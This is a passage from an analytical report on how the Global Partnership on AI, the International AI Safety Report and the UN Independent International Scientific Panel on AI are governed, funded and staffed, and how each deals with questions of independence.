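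To attract members, the founders had also suggested that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. Brookings blames the resulting uncertainty for frequent staff turnover and a loss of early momentum. It estimates that a new international body needs at least US$5 million to US$7 million a year, guaranteed for five years.

The confusion about purpose dated from the bargain of 2020. According to Brookings, experts joined believing they would recommend policy, while the United States and some large European countries insisted that policy belonged to governments. The experts became frustrated and produced little of use. Meanwhile the OECD, with its own network of experts, produced a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and a project to track AI incidents. Under its rules, the partnership invited the OECD into every working group to prevent overlap, but experts who wanted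 to influence governments still had good reason to prefer the OECD's network.

Brookings published this account in September 2024, two months after the OECD took a much larger role in the partnership, and it favours the OECD at nearly every point. It cites no survey of the experts and no study of how governments used the reports. Its criticism of the structure is the easiest to check, and the terms of reference and CEIMIA's own targets support it. The claim that there were few useful results is harder to judge, because CEIMIA's long list of outputs doesn't show whether they were useful.

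But the design had advantages. Membership grew from 15 to 29 in four years and came to include Argentina, Brazil and Senegal, which Brookings calls an impressive diplomatic achievement. The centres gave experts a staff that did not answer to the OECD, and they could start a practical project without waiting for every government to agree on policy. In December 2023 the members were still promising to strengthen the partnership's "unique and independent identity", according to India's Press Information Bureau.

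CEIMIA had also begun to bring experts and governments closer together. In September 2023 it and the Paris centre held the first Innovation Workshop, where 59 government representatives from 18 countries spent two days with 19 of the partnership's experts working out projects that governments wanted. The workshop was a sensible remedy, but it came more than three years after the partnership's launch.

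An established institute can provide a centre with staff and premises from the start. But Canada and France hosted all the Partnership's centres, and the other members had no duty to fund them. Those members had little reason to promote work they saw as Canadian or French, and the centres had a strong incentive to serve the interests of the governments that paid them.

### The merger with the OECD

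In January 2024 a group of 18 members began to discuss the partnership's future. On 7 March the group put two options to the Executive Council, according to the OECD (2024). The partnership could keep its governance but move the secretariat out of the OECD, or it could form a new joint body with the OECD under the old name. The council chose the joint body the same day, and members announced it in New Delhi that July. The joint body brought together all the OECD's members and six other countries, 44 in total.

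The OECD already had regular dues and its own staff, so the merger eased the shortage of money. Countries that join now pay €20,000 a year, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. Even if all 46 current member countries paid that amount, the total would be only €920,000, far less than Brookings' estimate of what an independent body needs.

The experts joined the OECD's own network to form a community of more than 500, but they lost formal power. A plenary of governments now meets twice a year to approve the work programme and endorse policy documents. Business, civil society, trade unions and technical experts can speak there but have no vote. A steering group prepares proposals between meetings. It includes some non-government members, but the OECD does not mention in its description an equal split between governments and experts like the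 one in the old committee.

The merger also reversed part of the concession to Washington. In a December 2024 speech, *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Summit*, the OECD defended the new arrangement as a place to share experience, improve the evidence on AI and develop "policy standards and guidance". Kratsios had promised in 2020 that the partnership would not develop such standards or guidance. Policy work has returned, but governments make the decisions, as the United States and the large European countries had wanted all along.

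The three centres survived with a smaller official role and now work together in what they call a network operations centre. Projects that the OECD coordinates and governments agree on carry the partnership's name, while the centres' more experimental projects are only "associated" with it. CEIMIA presents this division as a strength, because the centres can test ideas while the OECD looks for consensus. However, governments can also ignore the centres' work more easily, since no plenary has endorsed it.

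By 2026 the partnership's members were 46 countries and the European Union. Malta and Saudi Arabia had joined since the merger. Its ministerial council met in New Delhi in February, alongside India's AI summit. In May the three centres held their fourth Innovation Workshop, in Brazil, to choose ideas for their next projects. About 75 people from more than fifteen countries took part, according to CEIMIA's *Innovation Workshop Associated with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026), compared with 140 from 36 countries at the Tokyo workshop a year earlier.

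By then, the end date for the federal payment listed in Canada's register had passed, and CEIMIA was looking for more varied sources of income. It said the workshop's topics reflected Canadian priorities and that it intended to align its future work with Canada's forthcoming national AI strategy.

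## The International AI Safety Report, led by an academic and staffed by a government

In November 2023, the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The countries that attended, along with the European Union and the UN, agreed to support a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the report. Bengio had won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, and had founded Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. He had far more control over the report than the Global Partnership's experts had over their work.

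In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio describes his task as a mandate from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. British procurement records list him as a minister's direct appointment. Both are accurate, and much of the argument about the Safety Report comes from the difference between them.

Bengio and the UK government both named the IPCC as an inspiration for the Safety Report, but they left out the IPCC's most distinctive feature, which is that governments meet to approve the text.

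### Who comments and who decides

The British government published the drafting rules in February 2024 in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*. They give Bengio the final say on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. He also appoints senior advisers, who have included the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. The writers may use high-quality work that has not been peer-reviewed, but they may not recommend policies.

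Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. Each country at the Bletchley summit could nominate one member, as could the EU, the UN and, later, the OECD. Some countries chose professors, others chose officials, and Japan chose Hiroaki Kitano of Sony Group. Bengio chairs the panel, which meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. According to the UK government, members are also supposed to promote the findings in their own countries.

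Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the review of the latest edition. Outside specialists read early versions of the sections in their fields. The panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society then commented on a combined draft. The writers, two lead writers and Bengio decided which comments to use. The IPCC publishes its review comments and the replies to them, but the rules for this report don't require that, so readers can't see what a company or government asked for or whether it got it.

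If the panel can't agree, Bengio decides. Members who still object can have their views printed in a footnote or an appendix. Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, did this in the first edition, Bengio's *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (2024). Seoighe found the tone excessively negative and worried that policymakers would think the outlook bleak whatever they did. He also called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission. The contents pages of the two later editions list no section for differing views. That could mean the panel was satisfied, or that its members saw little point in objecting formally.

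The British government wrote the rules for the first two publications only and said the rules should be reviewed before any more were published. Bengio and colleagues describe much the same roles in 2026, with one difference of emphasis. They say the writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content, whereas the rules give one person the final decision. According to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the chair's views, even though he is ultimately responsible for it.

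### Staff in a ministry, writers on Mila's payroll

Most of the secretariat works in the UK's AI Security Institute, which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025 and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The January 2025 edition named eight staff there and two at Mila. A year later there were nine at the institute and five at Mila. The secretariat helps to recruit writers, organise the panel, gather its comments and coordinate the edits that follow. It also advises Bengio on making the text suitable for policymakers, which gives civil servants some influence over the presentation, though they can't decide the content.

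The writers are contracted separately, through Mila. DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial, the purchasing office DSIT shares with the energy ministry, recorded the first contract in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Mila received £200,000 for the interim and full editions, without having to compete for the contract. The contract is dated August 2024, three months after the interim edition came out.

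The second contract, for the 2026 edition, was worth £720,000. DSIT again held no competition, and explained why in a notice, *International Resource* (2025). It argued that the writers had to be accountable to Bengio as chair, and that hiring them through "Yoshua's organisation" would create a direct link that no other supplier could offer. Mila would find, employ and pay the writers, designers, proofreaders and copy-editors.

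This is a sensible way to stop a ministry from managing the scientists who advise it. It also means that the government gave an uncontested contract to an institute its own appointee had founded. DSIT recorded that it had prepared a conflicts assessment, but the notice doesn't give the assessment's conclusions. Bengio's link to Mila has since weakened. By February 2026 he was a scientific adviser to Mila and scientific director of LawZero, a non-profit he set up to develop safer AI, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

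The British government also paid £62,820 for translation of the 2026 edition, according to Contracts Finder (2025), its website for public contracts. The three contracts total about £983,000, excluding the salaries of the civil servants in the secretariat and the unpaid time of outside reviewers. Even if Mila had spent the whole £720,000 on the 2026 edition's 33 writers, each would have received about £22,000 on average, so most must have depended on other employers, much as IPCC authors do.

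The UK still hosted the report and was its main funder when the 2026 edition appeared. Mila's contract was due to end on 31 March 2026, so a third full edition would need new funding or a contract extension.

### Three editions and two updates

The first edition took six months and appeared in May 2024, in time for a summit in Seoul. Bengio published the second edition, which was the first full one, as *International AI Safety Report* (2025) shortly before a summit in Paris. The third came out in February 2026, before a summit in India.

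| | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts involved | 75 | 96 | More than 100 |
| Writers, apart from the chair | 17 | 30 | 33 |
| Countries on the panel | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| International organisations on the panel | EU, UN | EU, OECD, UN | EU, OECD, UN |
| Companies that reviewed the draft | None | 14 | 18 |
| Time since the previous milestone | 6 months after Bletchley | 8 months | 12 months |
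| Scope | General-purpose AI and a wide range of its risks | The same, with more on open-weight models | Risks that arise from the most capable systems |

Governments and international organisations nominated 33 of the 96 experts who worked on the January 2025 edition. Bengio, who held his post through the British government, appointed the other 62, 30 as writers and 32 as senior advisers. Announcements have sometimes made the governments' part sound larger than it was. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), for example, describes all 96 as nominees of countries and international organisations.

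The biggest change in procedure was to let companies contribute. Bengio kept them out of the first edition to avoid conflicts of interest, although Kitano of Sony sat on the panel as Japan's nominee. He then invited them to submit evidence, because they had driven most of the recent advances and had done some of the research that his writers cited. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed both later editions. OpenAI reviewed only the 2026 edition, and the Chinese developer Zhipu reviewed only the one before it.

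The number of civil society organisations reviewing the report also rose, from 19 to 30. "Civil society" is a loose label here, since the 2026 list includes NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry.

The report's scope widened in 2025 and narrowed in 2026. In May 2024 Bengio promised that the next edition would have more on the environment and on the "AI divide" between countries that can develop advanced systems and those that can't. The January 2025 edition had a section on each. The 2026 edition has neither, and also omits bias, privacy and copyright. It focuses on "emerging risks" such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, though it keeps a section on jobs and adds one on human autonomy. It also uses new forecasts and scenarios from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute.

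Even a yearly report can be out of date on the day it appears. Writing on the first full edition ended on 5 December 2024, and before publication OpenAI announced test results for its o3 model, which did much better than earlier models in programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a two-page note telling readers to bear in mind that AI had become more capable since the risk assessments were written. He admitted that he was among the experts who had recently thought one of the results out of reach.

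The team then began publishing shorter updates between editions. The first, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, came out in October and covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. The second, by Bengio and colleagues, came out in November and covered technical safeguards and risk management. Both relied on writers who were also preparing the 2026 edition, so the updates needed no separate organisation.

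### The American refusal

Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce represented the United States on the panel for the first two editions. The November 2025 update still listed 30 countries. In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed 29, and the United States was not among them.

Bengio confirmed that the US government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. It is unclear whether it objected to the contents or was withdrawing from international commitments in general, as it had from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January. China, the EU and the UK stayed on the panel. American companies also stayed on as reviewers, so they were more involved in the report than their own government.

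### The case for a single editor

Speed is the clearest advantage. The Safety Report went from commission to first publication in six months, a small fraction of the time the IPCC needs. Bengio could choose writers and settle disputed sentences without a vote. He could also add the note on o3 within weeks, which would have been very hard if 30 governments had to agree on what the results meant.

That speed made the first edition less thorough. Bengio acknowledged that it covered several important issues only briefly or not at all. He also limited outside comment, and the organisations he thanked for their feedback were all based in the UK. Later editions had more reviewers and still kept to a roughly yearly schedule, so the early gaps seem to have come more from the six-month deadline than from the report's design.

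A single editor also makes it clear who is responsible. Readers who think the Safety Report has misjudged the evidence know that Bengio approved the wording, whereas governments, experts and support centres shared responsibility in the Global Partnership.

The panel cannot remove the report's chair, and only the British government decides whether to reappoint him. He has warned publicly that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival. This is a bias rather than a conflict of interest, but the usual remedy of adding people with other views is less effective when the chair makes the final decisions.

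The texts offer some reassurance that the chair did not impose his own fears on the report. The first edition reported broad agreement that existing systems could not escape human control, and found no strong evidence that they would help anyone make biological weapons. Seoighe, a member of the panel, still found the tone too dark.

The third advantage is that no government can cut a finding or hold up publication, as governments have done at the IPCC. The American refusal removed a country from the list of nominees, but publication went ahead as planned.

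The drawback is that governments have committed themselves to very little. The latest edition states that the panel gave only technical feedback, so a minister who dislikes a finding can point out that nobody in the government approved it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommends a middle course for the UN, in which a council could amend a report's wording if two-thirds of its members agreed. This would stop a single state from blocking a report and give the majority a reason to defend it, but it would also let a large enough group of states remove a sentence that the scientists thought was correct. The British arrangement seems better for a report meant mainly to describe the evidence, though it leaves someone else to persuade governments.

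### The case against it

The narrower scope has made the Safety Report less useful to many of the countries that support it. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw tied AI safety in the Global South to inclusion and to fair access to computing power and data, which are close to the subjects the report had just dropped. The government of a country with no advanced AI developers may well care more about whether it can obtain the technology, or whether a foreign system works in its languages, than about a model's ability to resist human control.

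Bengio responds that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest, and that the UN Panel can cover broader concerns. This is convincing only if the UN Panel does cover what the Safety Report leaves out. The 2026 edition is shorter and easier to use. Its conclusion begins on page 146, compared with page 214 a year earlier.

The narrower scope also affected who wrote the report. Hoda Heidari, Deborah Raji and Emma Strubell, known for work on fairness, audits of AI systems and AI's energy use, helped write the January 2025 edition but not the 2026 one. The 2026 writers included staff of Apollo Research, Forethought and SaferAI, which all work mainly on the dangers of advanced AI. Nearly all the writers worked in Europe or North America, though Kwan Yee Ng, of Concordia AI in Beijing, was an exception.

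The reviewers were not entirely separate from the writers either. Five of the 30 civil society organisations that commented on the 2026 draft also employed one of its writers. Rishi Bommasani, who has praised the Safety Report, helped to write all three editions. None of this is improper, and a young field has few experts to choose from.

Still, only four of the 17 writers who worked on the first edition also wrote the third, although two others advised Bengio on it. He has also involved prominent sceptics. Sayash Kapoor, a writer on the last two editions, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser on all three, have argued that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. They can challenge a claim before publication, which is more useful than criticising it afterwards. The geographic makeup of the writing group is harder to defend, because panel members from Kenya or Indonesia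 can comment on a draft but can't decide what the first version contains.

The report's most serious weakness is its dependence on the UK. DSIT appoints the chair, houses most of the secretariat and pays Mila. The UK's panel member for the January 2025 edition was DSIT's chief scientific adviser. The AI Security Institute tests advanced models, so it does research in the field that its secretariat staff help to assess. The Potsdam Institute was in a similar position when it housed an IPCC support unit.

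Bengio has said that the British government's agreement to the writers' complete independence was important to him, and he thanked it for its operational support. The text is Crown copyright, but its open licence lets anyone republish it. In 2025 the Safety Report also moved from the government's website to its own (UK government, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025). These steps do more to protect the report's content than its reputation. *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* (Ali, 2025) calls it a "U.K. government report", and a diplomat from a country less friendly to Britain could easily describe it the same way.

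Independence from day-to-day interference also doesn't guarantee that the work will continue. Bengio's appointment and Mila's contract have both been renewed for about a year at a time, so if the British government lost interest, it could end the series without rejecting any of its findings. In January 2025 DSIT promised to provide the secretariat until governments agreed on a suitable long-term international home. It mentioned talks at the UN and among the national safety institutes, but a year later the staff were still in the same British institute. According to Mila, Bengio now also co-chairs the UN Panel.

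## How the UN Panel on AI was set up

When governments adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, they agreed to create a scientific panel on AI within the UN but left its design for later. The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor Gómez Hernández, led the negotiations, which began in January 2025. They issued five drafts in four months, and the biggest changes concerned how much say governments should have over the scientists.

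### A plenary of governments, or no link at all

The Group of 77 and China (G77), a bloc of 134 developing countries, wanted a panel similar to the IPCC. Its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), which Iraq delivered in February, asked for a plenary of governments, a bureau elected by governments, and working groups of independent scientists. The bloc also wanted the Panel to be able to commission studies where research was lacking, particularly on developing countries.

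At the end of February, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández outlined a panel without a plenary in the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The paper proposed open nominations, with a selection committee to oversee the choice of experts. In March the G77 firmly rejected the committee as unnecessary, since governments would elect the bureau themselves. The G77 argued that the Panel could balance political legitimacy with scientific credibility only if states and scientists each had a defined role.

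Tony Oweke, the G77's former negotiator, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that the richer countries of the Global North opposed any channel through which governments could influence the Panel. He describes the G77's request as a "tenuous link" that would let governments give administrative guidance and have more say in nominations. This understates the G77's first request, which was for a plenary and an elected bureau, the main channels of government control at the IPCC. The G77 may have settled for less as the talks went on.

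### How the design changed between March and August

| Date in 2025 | Experts | Who would choose them | Governments' regular contact with the Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 March | An Expert Committee of 20 and an Advisory Committee of 40 | The Secretary-General appoints the 20; the General Assembly elects the 40 | A yearly public dialogue on AI governance |
| 15 May | One panel of 40 | A separate committee of 20, half of it elected by governments | A new Plenary on AI, twice a year |
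| 4 June | One panel of 40 | The Secretary-General proposes a closed list; the Assembly appoints | One discussion a year in the Assembly, plus the dialogue |
| 26 August (adopted) | One panel of 40 | The Secretary-General proposes a list; the Assembly appoints | Up to two discussions a year in the Assembly, plus the dialogue |

CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* sets out the March version. The Expert Committee would have controlled everything the Panel published, and the Advisory Committee would only have contributed to it. The Assembly would have divided the 40 advisory seats equally among the UN's five regional groups, eight to each. Even these elected members would have served in a personal capacity and could not have spoken for their governments.

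Business groups mostly liked the March draft. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) welcomed a small panel that could move quickly, but wanted it to include experts from companies. The ICC also asked for a clear statement that the Panel would do no new research, the opposite of what the G77 had requested.

Governments reviewed the March draft five times between 1 April and 12 May, according to the timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. The next version merged the two committees into one panel of 40. As CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* explains, an Independent Appointment Committee would choose the members. The Secretary-General would appoint half of that committee, and a new Plenary on AI would elect the other half from governments' nominees. The Plenary would also discuss the Panel's work and offer suggestions. Of all the drafts,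 this one came closest to what the G77 wanted, although the Plenary's listed tasks did not include approving reports.

The Plenary and the Appointment Committee stayed in the draft for less than three weeks. On 4 June the two ambassadors sent out a shorter text without them. Their covering letter (United Nations, 2025) referred to "bridging proposals" on points where governments still disagreed. The new version, *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (United Nations, 2025), would have the Secretary-General hold an open call and recommend exactly 40 people. It also weakened a safeguard by only encouraging candidates to disclose their interests, which the March draft had required.

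A further draft on 24 June made disclosure compulsory again. According to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, the draft's other additions included a ban on UN employees joining the panel, a limit of two members per nationality and the exclusion of military AI.

On 17 July, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) put what they hoped was the final text under a silence procedure, in which a draft passes unless a government objects by a deadline, in this case one o'clock the next afternoon. The text that the Assembly adopted more than five weeks later was slightly different, so at least one government had probably objected. The United Nations draft of July capped the number of members from one institution. The adopted text caps the number from one country and gives special weight to candidates nominated by governments, neither of which the July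 draft did. These changes slightly increased states' influence over who sat on the Panel, but not over what it wrote.

### The Oxford alternative

In April, while governments were still discussing two committees, a group at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published a plan that would have given states much more power. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposed replacing the 40 advisers with a council of 40 member states, which the General Assembly would elect for three years. The council would approve the list of experts and the final report. It could change the experts' wording by a two-thirds majority, which meant 27 votes if every state took part. Any state that lost such a vote could add a dissenting footnote.

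Approval of the whole report also needed two-thirds, so 14 states could have withheld it. The G77 has 134 of the UN's 193 members, which is more than two-thirds. If the council had mirrored the UN's membership, the G77 would have held about 28 seats, enough to rewrite a passage without outside support. Morse and colleagues did want a norm that the leading AI countries would have seats, and G77 members rarely share a single interest in a technical question. Even so, governments that opposed any political channel would have had good reason to dislike this one.

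Under the plan, an Expert Committee of 15 to 20 people would write the annual report. Anyone whom a company or government currently employed or paid substantial consulting fees could not serve on it, but former employees could apply. Companies could still supply evidence without controlling how it was summarized. Their researchers could join the four working groups below the committee, each with 15 to 20 specialists, at most three of whom could have ties to industry or civil society. A separate industry council would meet the committee at least three times a year.

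Governments adopted neither half of the Oxford rule. The UN was the only employer whose staff they barred from the Panel. The Oxford rule would have kept the members who now work for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce off the committee that wrote the report. It would also have been hard to apply to public research bodies. For example, Qinghua Lu works at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and it is unclear whether a scientist there should count as a government employee.

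### What the General Assembly adopted

The Assembly passed resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) contains these main rules:

- Forty members serve in a personal capacity for three years.
- No more than two members may have the same nationality or the same affiliation, and UN employees may not serve.
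- Candidates must disclose all conflicts of interest when they are nominated, and members must keep doing so after appointment.
- The Panel reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain.
- It publishes one summary report a year, which may inform policy but not prescribe it, and thematic briefs whenever it sees a need.
- It elects two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs.
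- The co-chairs update the Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views. The Panel presents its report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies and civil society that the same resolution created.

The UN Panel is therefore an assessment body, and the G77 did not get the power to commission research. Governments have no vote on the Panel's reports, and the resolution does not entitle them to see a draft. On paper, they have less influence over the text than the panel members who comment on the Safety Report have over that report.

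Governments have more influence over appointments, but it is limited. The Secretary-General must give "due consideration" to their nominees, and the Assembly can refuse the proposed list. The list has forty names for forty seats, so governments cannot choose one candidate over another.

The exclusion of military AI will sometimes be hard to apply, because the same model can help a criminal or an army break into a computer network, and research on that ability is relevant to both. The Panel can presumably describe the ability as long as it does not discuss military use, but this may leave its account of some security risks incomplete.

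### What the resolution leaves open

The resolution specifies very little about how the Panel should work. According to Oweke, governments settled for a vague text because they could not agree on detailed principles. The UN Panel's leaders have to work out the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval themselves, whereas at the IPCC the plenary decides them.

The resolution does not specify whether the members decide by vote or by consensus, or whether outside experts must review a draft. Members have to disclose their interests, but the resolution does not assign anyone to examine the disclosures or define which interests are serious enough to disqualify someone. It also has no procedure for replacing a member who resigns.

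The resolution also doesn't make clear whether members can serve a second term. The March draft allowed this, and it gave the first Expert Committee only two years so that the whole Panel would not change at once. Both provisions were left out of the resolution, so all forty terms end together in early 2029.

According to *Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5* (2026), participants at a meeting a week before the appointments thought that the Panel still needed clear rules on authorship, review and decision-making. The lack of rules let the scientists design their own procedures without negotiating them with 193 governments, but they had to do this while writing their first report.

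### Choosing forty people from 2,600

The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and attracted more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Three UN bodies screened the applications: the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), and UNESCO, which deals with education, science and culture. About one applicant in 65 was successful.

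The public selection criteria include expertise, range of disciplines, gender, geography and nomination by a government. The United Nations does not explain in its account how the reviewers weighed these criteria, so applicants and governments can't tell how much a government's nomination helped. The Assembly appointed the whole list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

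The Panel has 19 women and 21 men, of 37 nationalities. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, the most that the rules allow. The biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members* show that most members are university professors. Others work for companies, for non-profit organisations such as the health group PATH, or for research institutes such as Zhejiang Lab in China. Princeton and ETH Zurich also have two members each, the most allowed from one institution.

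Nationality is a poor guide to where the Panel's members work. Eight come from African countries, but only Vukosi Marivate, at the University of Pretoria, and Joyce Nakatumba Nabende, at Makerere University in Uganda, have their main posts at African universities. Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal works at Princeton, Rita Orji of Nigeria at Dalhousie University in Canada, and Mennatallah El-Assady of Egypt at ETH Zurich. Tegawendé Bissyandé co-founded an AI centre in Burkina Faso but is a professor in Luxembourg.

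Panel members who come from poorer countries but work at universities in rich ones may know a great deal about AI in their home countries. But universities in poorer countries gain less of the experience and contacts that come from taking part. A limit on nationality could not have fixed this. The Assembly would have needed a rule about where candidates work, which would have further reduced an already small pool of specialists.

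The Panel also has members who have worked on the Safety Report. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021, as co-chairs. Another member, Hoda Heidari, is a former Safety Report writer.

### A secretariat from several UN agencies

Governments did not want the UN digital office to run the secretariat alone, according to Oweke, and they expected the UN to provide only administrative and logistical help. The March draft named the digital office, the ITU and UNESCO as sources of staff, but the June draft dropped all three. The adopted resolution asks the Secretary-General to arrange support "within existing resources" from across the UN system, and mentions only a working group of the agencies with an interest in AI.

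The digital office, the ITU and UNESCO screened the candidates for the panel, and in practice they now also provide two-thirds of the staff who support it. The July report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists 21 people in the secretariat. Nine work for the digital office, including its head, Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the secretariat. Another nine are rapporteurs, five from the ITU and UNESCO and four from the UN's human rights office, its industrial development agency and its peacekeeping department.

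The United Nations says that the secretariat does not direct the Panel's scientific work and that no part of the UN reviews or approves the findings. But it lists "other substantive support" among the secretariat's tasks, if the Panel asks for it. That is a broader role than Oweke thought governments had agreed on.

The last three staff members have the most sensitive job, helping with drafting and editing. They come from the United Nations University, the UN's research and teaching institution. They answer to the Panel on the content and language of its reports, and to the university on administrative matters such as contracts and leave. If an official in the digital office wanted a softer paragraph on surveillance, the drafters would have to refer the request to the Panel. They must also meet the secretariat's deadlines and share what they produce, so officials can see the text but can't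 dictate changes.

The Safety Report has a similar arrangement, in which the writers are on Mila's payroll and answer to Bengio. The separation is weaker at the UN, because the drafters are supposed to be independent of UN agencies and the university belongs to the same system. This arrangement is still better than having the digital office employ the drafters directly.

The Panel's members have the legal status of UN experts on mission. Each has promised not to seek or accept instructions about the work from any government or other source.

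### A report in about three months

The Panel had four months from its first meeting to get something ready for the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. In UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), Bengio and Ressa tell the General Assembly how it did this.

The members first agreed on seven subjects, each with its own working group:

1. advances in AI science;
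2. uses in science, health, education and agriculture;
3. the economy;
4. security and the environment;
5. human rights, information and democracy;
6. culture, personal autonomy and child safety;
7. management and governance.

Members ranked the groups and chose where they could contribute most. A volunteer in each group kept it on schedule but had no extra say over the text. Every member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings, and the whole Panel met online once a week.

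In April the members met for three days in Madrid and settled the report's structure and scope. They also created an editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, to make urgent decisions about the text. By the end, most members had two or three meetings a week. The Panel counted more than 60 virtual meetings, and Ressa said its members had spent far more time on the work than they expected. Morse and colleagues had warned that a small committee might struggle to staff every working group and write an annual report within a year, and had therefore proposed adding 60 to 80 specialists.

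The Panel also had to decide what to do if one member rejected a conclusion that the others supported. In Madrid it agreed that every member would read the finished text and either sign off or register a disagreement, which the Panel would print at the end of the report. This meant no single member could veto the report. No member registered a disagreement.

The report claims only "broad consensus" among the panel's forty members and explains that none of them has to endorse every point. Readers therefore can't tell which findings were contentious, or how large a majority a disputed finding needed. A member with a moderate objection also had good reason to keep quiet, because the alternative was to break publicly with 39 colleagues.

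Ressa acknowledged that agreement had required compromise and called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The IPCC faces similar criticism that the need for agreement makes its reports too cautious. Even so, the UN Panel's report warns that AI's abilities are improving faster than methods of managing the risks, and that this gap may lead to catastrophic outcomes. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that wait for solid proof of a harm may get it too late to act.

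The Panel published the report on 1 July. It has 46 pages before the references and covers several subjects that the Safety Report had dropped, including the environment and the AI divide. This partly supports Bengio's argument that the UN could take on the broader questions, but the coverage is thin, with security, technical systems and the environment sharing about three pages.

The haste also affected how the report was checked. Drafts of IPCC reports and the Safety Report go to outside reviewers, but the Panel had no regular way to consult outside experts, and Bengio told the Assembly only that it might set one up. The Panel's forty specialists could catch many of each other's mistakes, but each of the seven groups had only a handful of people who knew its subject well. The Panel called the report preliminary and a basis for wider consultation, which was fair, since its members had, in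 Ressa's words, "roughly a month" to argue over it.

### What is due in 2027

The UN originally announced the July publication as the Panel's first annual report. That report is now due in 2027, in time for the second Global Dialogue, which will be held in New York in May, according to the Panel's *Preliminary Report* page. The first full assessment will therefore take about 15 months from the members' appointment, which is longer than the Safety Report usually takes but far shorter than an IPCC cycle.

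The co-chairs also plan shorter thematic briefs. Subjects under discussion in June included AI and the environment, child safety, and whether existing rules on AI work. Bengio asked governments to pay for more in-person meetings because he thought the one in Madrid had made the preliminary report possible.

The General Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact later in 2027 and may then decide whether the Panel should continue in its present form. The review will come about halfway through the members' three-year terms, and governments that wanted a plenary could use it to ask for one again. Earlier drafts of the resolution required a review of the Panel, but the adopted version makes it optional and sets no end date for the Panel.

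## The dispute over the UN Panel's independence

Critics questioned the UN Panel's independence before its members had written anything. Some worried about the influence of governments, others about technology companies, donors or the co-chairs' leanings. Few have claimed that outside pressure changed a particular finding. Critics more often complain that the Panel publishes too little for anyone to check its independence.

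### The American objection and the recorded vote

On 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote in the General Assembly on the Secretary-General's list of forty nominees to the Panel. According to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 UN members did not vote.

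The American representative called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Her complaint was more about the UN's role than about the forty experts. Less than six months earlier, the United States had let the resolution that created the Panel pass without a vote.

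The United Nations answers that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is not a regulator and will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy. The Panel has no such powers, but its July report comes closer to giving advice than this answer suggests. The Panel calls for an urgent shift from moderating content to governing the systems that produce and spread it. It also describes a UN platform as a promising place for developers, governments and scientists to talk, and suggests that the Secretary-General's proposed Global Fund on AI may help poorer countries. An American official who suspects the UN of seeking a larger role could quote these passages. They also raise a question about the Panel's independence from the UN, because its members offer little evidence for their premise that the UN is the foremost forum for risks of this scale.

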